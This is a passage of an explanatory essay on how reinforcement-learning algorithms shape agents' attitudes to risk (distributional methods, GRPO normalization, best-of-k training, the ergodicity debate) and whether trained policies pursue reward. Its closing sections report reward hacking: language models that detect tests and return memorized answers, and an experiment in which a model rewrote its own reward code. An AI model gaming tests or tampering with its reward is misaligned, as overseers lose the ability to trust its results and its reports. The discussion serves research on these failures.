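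They also prove that training to maximize expected return may never settle on one return distribution. In their example, one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or -1 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 0, so under some tie-breaking rules the predicted distribution alternates forever between the two actions' distributions.

The predicted spread represents randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about whether the predictions are correct. A network could wrongly predict that an unfamiliar machine always pays out exactly 40 coins, and a rule that avoids spread would not guard against that mistake.

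### Choosing differently from the same predictions

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) made the choice rule adjustable. Its network takes a quantile level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the corresponding return. At level 0.1, for example, it outputs the return that separates the worst tenth of outcomes from the rest. For Risky, an accurate network would output 0 at levels below 0.5 and 100 at levels above 0.5.

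To evaluate an action, the agent samples 32 levels and averages the outputs. If it samples evenly between 0 and 1, it estimates the expected return, which is 50 for Risky. If it samples only between 0 and 0.8, it estimates CVaR at 0.8, which is 37.5. The agent therefore ranks Risky above Safe with the first method but below it with the second, even though the network and its predictions are the same.

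Dabney and colleagues compared several sampling rules on six Atari games, measuring average scores. Two risk-averse rules clearly outperformed the neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault*, but the more risk-averse of the two, CVaR at 0.1, lost some performance on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. A risk-seeking rule did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six games, whereas risk-seeking helped in Cliffworld. A rule based on human probability weighting performed almost identically to the neutral one. The researchers leave the advantage of risk aversion unexplained, but suggest that it may help agents stay alive longer, which in many games brings more reward.

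These experiments do not fully separate learning from choosing. The sampling rule also entered the training target, so each agent learned with its own attitude to risk. This design makes sense because a return distribution depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose the certain alternative to the sticking door is 10 coins instead of 45. An agent that maximizes the mean will press Risky once inside, so it predicts a 40% chance of 100 coins from trying the door. Under CVaR at 0.5, that prediction is worth 0, so the 10 coins look better. But an agent that used CVaR at 0.5 throughout would press Safe in the room. Trying the door would then give it an 80% chance of 40 coins, which is worth 24 by the same measure, so it should try the door. Changing the choice rule after training is therefore reliable for a single choice, but it can lead to the wrong choice when later choices change too.

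Ávila Pires and colleagues come closer to a clean separation with an agent called DηN, which takes the stock as an input. They trained it on a small grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. The cells next to the risky exit gave a penalty of 2 half the time, but that exit was still better on average. After training, they ran the same network at different levels of CVaR, changing only the starting stock. At low levels it went to the safe exit, and as the level rose it went to the risky one more often. It sometimes collected nothing, a poor result at every level, which the researchers attribute to estimation errors.

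The agent could respond in this way because the researchers varied the starting stock during training, so the network was trained on many targets. They found this variation essential. The experiment shows that one network can support several attitudes to risk, but not that an agent trained only to maximize expected return would become cautious if someone changed an input.

With another utility function, the starting stock can set a target return for the agent. In a grid with both positive and negative rewards, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained DηN to minimize the average distance between its return and a target, whether the return was above or below it. For each of eight targets from −8 to 7, its average return was within 0.15 of the target.

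More recent work uses the same technique for safety constraints. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a quantile network to predict costs. Averaging over all quantile levels gives a risk-neutral estimate, while averaging over only the highest, where costs are worst, gives a cautious one.

This flexibility depends on having predicted returns to reinterpret. Many policies are networks that output only action probabilities, so a trainer has to build in any attitude to risk during training. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) rank the episodes in each batch by total reward and weight them by rank. A pessimistic weighting gives the worst episodes more influence over the next update. They found that such weightings could reduce the costs from adverse events while increasing total reward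 in six simulated robot-navigation environments. The trained policy needs no return distribution when it acts, because its caution lies entirely in its action probabilities.

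## What training algorithms push policies toward in practice

Many standard algorithms depart from maximizing expected return, E[G], so a developer with no view about risk can still train a cautious or reckless policy. Developers introduce some of these departures on purpose, to keep training stable or to get more varied answers. Others arise because an algorithm must estimate averages from a limited number of samples.

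### The basic policy-gradient update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients, a family of methods that make sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples an episode, finds the parameter change that would most increase the log-probability of the actions taken, and scales that change by the return:

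update = G × ∇ log π(actions)

Averaged over episodes, this update points in the direction that raises E[G] fastest. If a policy presses the two buttons equally often and each coin gives one unit of reward, half of its episodes push it toward Safe with a strength of 40. The quarter in which Risky wins push it toward Risky with a strength of 100, and the quarter in which Risky loses do not push it. The average push is 20 toward Safe and 25 toward Risky, so the policy moves toward Risky.

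Single updates are noisy, and trainers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that this leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. A common choice is to sample several responses to one prompt and compare each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Including the response's own reward in that average only shrinks the update by a constant factor. With these steps alone, the average update still points toward higher E[G].

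### Clipped rewards

DQN, the early Atari agent, trained on clipped rewards, with every increase in the game's score counted as 1 and every decrease as −1. Scores differ greatly between games, and clipping let Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind use the same learning rate for every game.

Clipping rewards at 1 reverses the best choice between the buttons. Safe's 40 coins and Risky's 100 coins both become a reward of 1, and Risky's 0 stays at 0, so Safe has an expected return of 1 and Risky has 0.5. As with the earlier reward for winning at least 40 coins, raising Risky's top prize doesn't change its expected return.

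Clipping differs from ordinary risk aversion because it applies to each reward before the agent adds them up. Two separate payments of 1 coin count for more than one payment of 1,000, and a 60% chance of 1 coin beats a 50% chance of 1,000. The policy with the highest clipped return is risk-neutral in the number of rewards and ignores their size. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not tell large rewards from small ones, yet they trained it on clipped rewards and reported its results in unclipped game scores.

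### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

When developers train a language model on rewards, they often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. For a single choice, the penalized objective is

Σ π(a) Q(a) − b Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π₀ is the reference policy and b sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

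To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives Q(a) = b log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + b log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

b log Z − b KL(π, π\*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is never positive. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose the reward is one unit per hundred coins, so Safe is worth 0.4 and Risky 0.5. With b = 0.1 and a reference that presses each button half the time, the best policy's odds of pressing Risky rather than Safe are exp(5)/exp(4), or about 2.7 to 1, so it presses Risky 73% of the time. It would press Risky more than 99.9% of the time at b = 0.01 and 52% of the time at b = 1.

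The formula depends on payoffs only through Q, so a button paying exactly 50 coins in place of Risky would also get 73% of the presses. The 27% that go to Safe therefore do not come from an aversion to risk. But the best policy keeps part of any attitude to risk that the reference had. If the reference presses Safe nine times in ten, the same rewards and penalty raise Risky's share only from 10% to 23%. A language model's reference may have learned such a habit from human writing.

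The objective also differs from expected utility over coins because a mixture of options can be strictly better than any single option, as with the prospect-theoretic objective.

### Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards

DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes group-relative methods such as GRPO as the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, replaces G in the update.

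With binary rewards, if four of a group's eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.6 and the others get −0.4. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages would be 0.5 and −0.5 in the first group, and 0.875 and −0.125 in the second. The division therefore enlarges updates most when either correct or wrong answers are rare.

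Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective these updates follow. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. REINFORCE raises the average of p over prompts. The methods they study all raise the average of h(p), where h is some increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights its samples. For GRPO in large groups,

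h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

This follows from the slope of h at p, which is 1/√(p(1−p)), the reciprocal of the standard deviation of a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing the ordinary update by the standard deviation therefore gives the gradient of h(p). The slope is about 10 when p is 1% and 2 when p is 50%, so GRPO gives a small improvement on the harder prompt five times the weight. It gives the same extra weight to a prompt that the policy already solves 99% of the time.

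The table compares this ratio for several ways of weighting the samples.

| Weighting | Function h(p) | Weight at p = 1%, relative to p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 5 |
| GRPO with the variance in place of the standard deviation | log[p/(1−p)] | 25 |
| Training only on correct answers, sampling until enough appear | log p | 50 |

In practice, groups are finite and the ratio is much smaller. The exact formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives about 1.4 for groups of eight. A policy that solves a prompt 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups. Every reward then equals the group's mean, and the policy learns nothing from that group. The same happens when all eight answers are right. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are uninformative in one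 of these two ways on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. They also estimate that in large groups, the division raises the share of the learning signal coming from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and so returns to h(p) = p.

These functions change how the algorithm weighs improvements on different prompts. Under GRPO's large-group objective, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 4% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 60%, though the second improvement adds more than three times as many correct answers. On a single prompt with binary rewards, the policy with the highest p is still the best, because h increases with p. For example, if the trainer gives a reward of 1 for at least 60 coins and 0 for anything less, Risky is the best choice in every row of the table. Davis and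 Recht note that all of these objectives have the same optimum if a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly. They see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size. The two accounts are compatible. Multiplying the update for a single prompt by a positive number changes the step's length but not its direction. When many prompts share parameters, taking longer steps for some prompts gives them more weight relative to the others.

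The division also interacts with a divergence penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that if the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the division rescales both together, but if the trainer adds the penalty to the update afterwards, the division rescales only the reward. The penalty is then relatively weaker on the hardest and easiest prompts. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO with its own penalty settles on policies that do not follow the exponential formula derived above.

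### When the division changes the choice within a prompt

GRPO's neutrality within a prompt depends on binary rewards. *TreeRPO* (2025) gives an example with graded rewards, in which a group with rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 and a group with rewards 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 get identical advantages, because dividing by each group's standard deviation removes the difference between a large gain and a trivial one.

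Now suppose the trainer gives one unit of reward per coin and uses one coin toss for the whole group, so all presses of Risky win or lose together. Half the group presses each button. After a win, Risky has an advantage of 1 and Safe has −1, and after a loss the signs are reversed, regardless of how much more one button paid than the other. The updates therefore push the policy toward whichever button is more likely to pay more. If Risky instead paid 1,000 coins 30% of the time, the updates would favor Safe, which pays 40, even though Risky would average 300.

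In groups of two, the same thing happens even when each response gets its own toss. Gao and colleagues note that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. With separate tosses, the problem lessens in larger groups. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as the group grows, the division tends toward multiplying the whole update by a fixed positive number, which leaves its direction unchanged.

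Larger groups do not help when the responses are all scored against the same random outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied this case by training models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Reporting the true probability maximizes expected return under this reward. For an event with a 60% chance, reporting 60% earns −0.67 on average and reporting 99% earns −1.85.

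Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. The policy chose among 99 possible answers, from 1% to 99%. With GRPO, it learned to report 99% whenever the true probability was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. Its average calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.24. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect in cells. The errors were 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

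The cause is the same loss of scale as in the shared toss. As the policy concentrates on high probabilities, the rewards in a group vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake more than it shrinks the gain from being right. The policy becomes more confident, which increases the imbalance. Its expected return was lower than that of honest reporting, even though the developers had specified the reward correctly.

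Gao and colleagues describe another case in which group comparisons change the objective, even without the division. Some trainers keep a model's answers varied by rewarding a response for differing from the rest of its group, so each response affects the others' rewards. Subtracting the group's mean gives a response credit for lowering the others' rewards, whereas training on the group's total reward would penalize it for doing so. With two responses per prompt, a bonus for the distance between them raises both rewards equally, so subtracting the mean cancels it.

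In a test on survey questions, the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion. GRPO with two samples per question converged on the majority answer, and the squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

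A programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a program, run the tests and keep the one that works. For such uses, some developers train on the best reward among k attempts instead of the average. The measure is called pass@k when rewards are binary. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces the general idea to ReMax, an objective whose inventors first optimized it in simulators they could reset for another attempt.

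Training on the best of k attempts can favour an option with a worse average. Suppose Safe always pays 40 coins, while Risky pays 100 coins 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. Risky averages 30 coins, so Safe is better for one attempt. In two attempts, Risky pays at least once with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so its expected best result is 51 coins, compared with 40 for Safe.

A mixture does better still. If the policy presses Risky with probability x, the expected best of two is 40 + 36x − 25x², which peaks at 53 coins when x = 0.72, because an occasional Safe press makes it less likely that both attempts yield nothing. This policy is right for someone who keeps the better of two results, but it averages only 33 coins per attempt, so someone who uses it once gives up 7 coins on average, compared with always pressing Safe, for a chance at 100.

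Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, illustrate the effect with a policy that picks a number at random around an adjustable centre. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero above 1. As the number of attempts, k, increases, the best centre moves closer to 1. More attempts then exceed 1, but the best of the k attempts scores higher. They call the resulting policies "more risk tolerant".

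Walder and Karkhanis also trained language models on the MATH benchmark. Gemma 2 9B, trained on single attempts, solved 22.2% of problems in one attempt and 42.6% in sixteen. When trained on the best of eight attempts, it solved 20.7% in one attempt and 48.4% in sixteen. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, falling from 51.2% to 48.6% with one attempt and rising from 56.8% to 61.9% with sixteen. The drop in single-attempt accuracy was small in both models, and Walder and Karkhanis report that gradually changing k, the number of attempts scored together, during training can improve both measures.

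The number of samples can determine the objective. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes TailRL, which sums the best-of-k objectives, weighting each by 1/k. A trainer who samples N responses per prompt optimizes the sum up to k = N, whereas in REINFORCE extra samples only make the estimate of E[G] more precise.

Summing up to k = 2 gives 30 + 51/2 = 55.5 for the Risky button that wins 30% of the time and 40 + 40/2 = 60 for Safe. Summing up to k = 3 gives 77.4 for Risky and 73.3 for Safe. Of the two unmixed policies, pressing Safe therefore scores higher with two samples and pressing Risky scores higher with three. In the version that Ramasubramanian and colleagues use in practice, which also subtracts a group mean, the switch comes one sample later. A developer who thinks of the number of samples as a computing budget could change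 the policy's attitude to risk by increasing it.

### Early bad luck

Even an algorithm that tries to maximize average return has to estimate that average from experience, and its own choices determine what it experiences. Jerker Denrell and James March described one consequence, the hot-stove effect, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A learner that gets a bad early result from an option avoids it, and so never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. After a good early result, the learner keeps choosing the option until its estimate becomes accurate.

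Suppose a learner tries each of the original buttons once and then always presses the one with the higher average so far. Half the time, its first Risky press wins nothing, and it presses Safe forever. If Risky wins once and then loses twice, its average falls to 33, and the learner also settles on Safe. So at least five in eight such learners end up with 40 coins per press, although Risky averages 50.

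Yael Niv and colleagues (2002) found a similar effect in simulated bees that learned which flowers to visit. The researchers evolved the bees' learning rules for success at collecting nectar, and the bees came to avoid flowers with variable amounts. They did so because they learned quickly from recent results, not because the rules contained a dislike of variability.

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves a version of the effect for ε-greedy, a widely used algorithm that chooses the action with the highest average reward so far, except that with a small probability ε it chooses at random. In the paper's main example, one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If ε shrinks toward zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability that it chooses the certain action approaches 1.

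Random exploration does not prevent this. The algorithm pulls the risky lever almost every round while the lever's average is above zero, so the average soon changes. When the average is below zero, the algorithm pulls that lever only during exploration, and the average can stay wrong for a very long time.

The theorem compares actions with equal average returns, so maximizing E[G] doesn't favor any of them. When the risky action has a higher average, ε-greedy eventually learns to choose it, but simulations by Haupt and Narayanan show that the bias against risk can persist for a while. Real training runs are finite, so a temporary bias can still shape the final policy. Haupt and Narayanan prove that two corrections restore risk neutrality in their setting. One gives more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to take, and the other adds a bonus to the estimates of actions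 it has seldom tried.

Policy-gradient training has a related weakness. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that once excellent responses become unlikely enough, the model rarely samples them and so has little chance to learn from them. In one of their experiments, models had to make computer programs run faster. Models trained with GRPO or another method based on average reward ended up copying the original program. Models trained with TailRL wrote programs that ran 7.7 times as fast, counting the best of 1,024 attempts. The experiment does not isolate early bad luck as the reason the other models settled on copying, which looks like a safe choice.

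### Overestimation and pessimistic critics

Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, is biased in the opposite direction. It applies the Bellman equation to estimates of action values instead of the true values, so it uses the highest estimate in the next state. When the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to have a positive error.

Suppose the room behind the sticking door contains five machines, each paying 100 coins or nothing with equal chance, and the algorithm has tried each machine once. The probability that at least one paid out is 31/32, so the highest estimate averages about 97 coins, although the room's true value is 50. Since the door opens four times in five, trying it looks worth about 78 coins instead of 40, and the policy gives up its 45 certain coins. If every machine paid exactly 50, one try each would give the right answer. The error therefore favours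 options with variable results when the algorithm has little data about them.

If each action has its own estimate, this error corrects itself with enough experience, because the policy visits the room and the estimate is updated toward the return received there. A neural network shares its parameters across many situations, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. Many robot-control algorithms, including the popular TD3 and SAC, guard against this by using pessimistic estimates. They train a policy network (the actor) alongside two networks that predict expected return (the critics), and use the lower of the two predictions.

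If one critic estimates Risky at 80 coins and the other at 20, and both estimate Safe at 40, the algorithm uses 20 for Risky and ranks Safe higher. The lower of two numbers equals their mean minus half the difference between them, here 50 − 30. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, interpret this subtraction as risk aversion. They treat the critics' predictions as samples from a distribution and show that an agent with exponential utility over that distribution would value an action at roughly its mean minus a multiple of its variance.

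The match is only approximate. TD3 and SAC subtract the standard deviation of the predictions, not the variance. If the trainer doubles all rewards, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples. The kind of risk also differs. Nauman and Cygan say in an earlier version, *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), that distributional methods measure the randomness of returns, whereas these algorithms respond to uncertainty about the estimate. If both critics learn that Risky averages 50 coins, the pessimism disappears and the policy presses Risky, no matter how much the payments vary. Until the critics agree, the policy avoids options they disagree about, which can include a perfectly safe button it has hardly tried.

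That avoidance can bring back the hot-stove effect, since the critics never get the data that would resolve their disagreement. Nauman and Cygan therefore propose an algorithm that trains two actors. An optimistic actor collects experience, favoring actions on which the critics disagree, while a pessimistic actor supplies the predictions for training and is the one they evaluate. The algorithm outperformed the baselines in their tests on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks.

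### Repeated bets and the ergodicity argument

In some problems, the average return is a poor guide to what will happen, even if the algorithm knows that average exactly. Suppose an agent stakes all its wealth on a coin toss that multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, and repeats this 100 times. Each round multiplies wealth by 1.05 on average, so the mean after 100 rounds is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the original stake. But the median run, with 50 heads and 50 tails, leaves the agent with only (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times the original stake. The agent ends with more than it started with in only 14% of runs.

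The mean is high because of a few rare runs. Fewer than one run in 500 has at least 65 heads, but these runs contribute more than 90% of the mean.

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters uses such bets to criticize the use of expected values. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over a long time in a single copy. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic, because average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% per round, while the wealth of one gambler who keeps playing shrinks by about 5% per round in the long run. Peters argues that an individual lives through only one sequence of events and should therefore maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth.

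Dominik Baumann and colleagues applied the argument to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-ergodic Reward Increments* (2023). They warn that maximizing expected return can produce policies that will almost certainly end in disaster over a single long run. Their algorithm uses data to learn a transformation of the accumulated return, so that the expected change in the transformed return at each step matches the average change per step over a single long run. It then maximizes those changes. For a bet that multiplies wealth, the appropriate transformation is the logarithm.

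Suppose the agent can choose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. Staking everything maximizes its expected final wealth, while staking a quarter maximizes its growth rate. If it stakes a quarter, heads multiplies its wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, and after 100 rounds its median wealth is 1.9 times the original and its mean wealth 3.5 times.

Economists have objected that the argument attacks a position they do not hold. *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory also does not require anyone to maximize expected wealth. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth refuses to stake everything on even one toss, because the average change in its utility is negative, and it too would stake a quarter of its wealth. Paul Samuelson argued in 1971 that a long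 sequence of bets does not oblige everyone to adopt this utility function. An agent that values each extra unit of wealth equally can stake everything without being inconsistent, even if it knows it will almost certainly end up poor, because in rare runs it becomes immensely rich.

The economists are right about the theory, but Baumann and colleagues' warning still applies to a trainer who rewards final wealth without considering how widely outcomes vary around the average. She can fix this the same way as in the two-press game, by rewarding each round with the change in the logarithm of wealth. The policy with the highest expected return then stakes a quarter of its wealth.

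If she does reward final wealth, her algorithm may not find the policy that maximizes it, because it learns from samples. If the policy stakes everything in a batch of 100 episodes, there is an 84% chance that no episode has 65 or more heads. The average result in such batches is about 9 times the stake, far below the true mean of 131 times.

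## Whether a trained policy pursues reward

A policy can collect reward without aiming at it. In the coin example, a policy that has learned to press Risky might be pursuing coins, pressing whichever button is in a certain position, or pursuing the number that the trainer's program records. Only in the last case is reward its goal, but all three policies would earn the same reward in training. They would behave differently once the button moved or the program stopped counting.

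### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning does not by default produce policies that pursue reward. His argument begins with the policy-gradient update, G × ∇ log π(actions), in which the return, G, is only a multiplier. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and presses Risky with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and Safe otherwise. It starts at θ = 0, so it presses each button half the time, and the learning rate is 0.01. If it presses Risky and receives 100 coins, the update raises θ by 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it then presses Risky 62% of the time. If it instead presses Safe and receives 40 coins, the update lowers θ by 0.2, and it then presses Risky 45% of the time. The policy stores neither the 100 nor the 40. Doubling every reward and halving the learning rate would produce exactly the same changes to θ.

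The next premise is that an update makes a rewarded action more likely by strengthening the parts of the network that led to it. If the network pressed Risky because it detected coins, the update strengthens the connection between coins and pressing. Reward can become the goal in this way only if the network already represents reward and that representation helps produce the action. Turner thought this unlikely early in training, when a network has no information about its trainer's program. He expected the network to have acquired other goals by the time it could learn about reward.

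Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose the machine has a maintenance lever that adds 1,000 to the trainer's count but pays no coins. A reward optimizer would pull the lever rather than take 40 real coins that the program would not count. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward. If training never offers such a choice, a policy's behavior during training cannot show whether it meets the definition.

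Policy-gradient methods also learn only from actions the policy samples. If an untrained policy pulls the lever once in a billion episodes, a run of a million episodes will probably contain no pulls, and so no update that makes pulling it more likely. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy usually assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that an agent in the real world cannot do this, since some actions would destroy it. He adds that a capable agent that wanted coins would have a reason to avoid the lever, because it could predict that the resulting update would make it want something else.

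This premise implies only that training which never samples the lever neither reinforces nor discourages pulling it. Because a network shares parameters across situations, updates from other tasks could still lead the policy to pull the lever the first time it encounters one.

Turner argues that although training selects policies for their reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If coins drop into a tray in every rewarded episode, selection alone cannot favour a policy that wants reward over one that wants coins. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making it their main concern. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same comparison, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about having many descendants.

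### Reward and utility

Turner also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, while a reward determines how an update changes the network. Trainers often reward things they do not value. For example, a trainer might give 5 units of reward for each step toward the buttons to help a slow learner find them, although she does not care about steps.

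Turner is right that a reward function need not describe what the trained network pursues. But a trainer can use reward to express her own preference, as the trainer in the two-press game did with the square root of total coins.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, makes a related distinction for humans and animals. Standard theory gives reward two roles, as the signal that updates an agent and as the quantity the agent tries to maximize. He argues that in natural agents these are different things. A reward signal, such as the one that sugar triggers, provides evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximize, much as the image on the retina provides evidence about distance. He shows that, under simple assumptions, a standard learning rule still converges on the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading,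 as sugar would be for an agent whose hidden target was healthy eating.

Such an agent would have no reason to manufacture its own reward signals, since they would be false evidence. But this account assumes that the mind already has a target that the signals are evidence about. It describes one way the two roles could separate, but does not show that they separate this way in AI systems.

### A learning algorithm inside the policy

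In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. Model-free methods adjust a policy without learning to predict the consequences of actions. The writer Gwern Branwen objects that the argument fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that is itself a learning algorithm.

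Suppose one of two buttons pays a coin 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Before each press, there is a 1% chance that the two rates swap. A network with no memory can learn only a fixed preference, so if it has learned to press the left button, it will keep pressing it after a swap until further training changes its parameters.

A network that receives its past rewards as input can do better, and REINFORCE pushes it toward using them in whatever way yields the most reward. The best policy tracks the probability that the buttons have swapped. After an unbroken run of wins, this probability is about 1%. One loss raises it to 5%, a second to 20% and a third to 51%, so the best policy switches buttons after three losses in a row. It can do this after training has stopped, with its parameters fixed.

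The trained network adjusts its actions to the rewards it observes, although the update that trained it used reward only as a multiplier. Branwen's example therefore shows that we can't infer how a trained policy treats reward from how the training algorithm treats it. It does not show how often networks learn to adjust to reward in this way. In the example, the network received its past rewards as input, and the rewarded action kept changing, so no fixed habit worked well. The one-press machine has neither feature. A language model that receives test results while it works on thousands of different programming problems may have both.

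### Systems that search for reward

Designers program some systems to choose actions by searching for high reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses, a second network called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The complete system optimizes the reward model's score, whatever the language model has learned to pursue.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is harder to classify. It uses a network to estimate the average result from each position, and it searches through possible continuations. Its reward depends only on whether it wins, draws or loses. Branwen observes that such programs, when ahead, will give up pieces or territory if doing so makes victory more certain, and he concludes that they optimize reward. Turner answers that the network's estimates might instead track something that correlated with winning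 in the past, such as capturing pieces, and that the search would then optimize those estimates.

Suppose the network estimates that a capturing move has a 60% chance of winning, when the true chance is 40%, and correctly estimates 50% for a quiet move. A search that looks one move ahead chooses the capture. A search that reaches the end of the game in every line replaces the estimates with actual results and chooses the quiet move. So whether the system pursues reward depends on how much of its choice comes from search that reaches real rewards. Training algorithms for current language models mostly don't include such searches, although a model may learn to do something similar.

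### What researchers select for

Another reply is that selection also happens across training runs. Researchers compare methods by the reward that the resulting policies obtain, and keep the best ones. Over time, this could favour methods that produce reward optimizers, even if no single run favours them. But this selection has the same limit as selection within a run. A reward optimizer outscores a policy that pursues coins only in tests where pursuing coins does not maximize reward. Researchers who notice such a case will often repair the test or reject the policy, though cases they miss could still influence which methods they keep.

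Training on many different tasks gives more reason to expect a policy to pursue reward than training on one. A policy trained only on coin machines can do well by pursuing coins. If training also includes essays, mazes and programs, pursuing coins doesn't help with most tasks, but working out what the grader will reward helps with all of them. Turner accepted in 2022 that a broad set of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking in this way, but noted that it would equally favour agents that simply do each rewarded activity.

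Turner has since withdrawn one of his premises. A language model learns to predict large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it already has the concept of reward. Its reasoning can therefore mention reward from the first episode, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner says he did not appreciate this in 2022 and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

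### Reward hacking

Many people took the frequent reward hacking of recent language models as evidence against Turner's argument. In a typical case, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests writes one that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two phenomena. In specification gaming, the system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, as the model does here. In reward optimization, the system pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes its reward. He considers almost all the observed cases to be specification gaming, which his argument did not rule out.

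A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues gives this reply some support. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, first in mild ways such as flattering users and then in more blatant ones. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote that code in fewer than one trial in 500. The model had not been trained to rewrite the code, so the result also shows that gaming one kind of task can generalize to tampering with reward.

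Because of this distinction, reward hacking is only weak evidence for or against the claim that a model pursues reward. A model that returns memorized answers may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned to treat passing the tests as completing the task. Its written reasoning does not establish which is true. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a high reward may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training text, or planning to use reward to achieve something else.

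### Policies that learned a correlate of reward

The clearest evidence that a policy can earn reward without pursuing it comes from small games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

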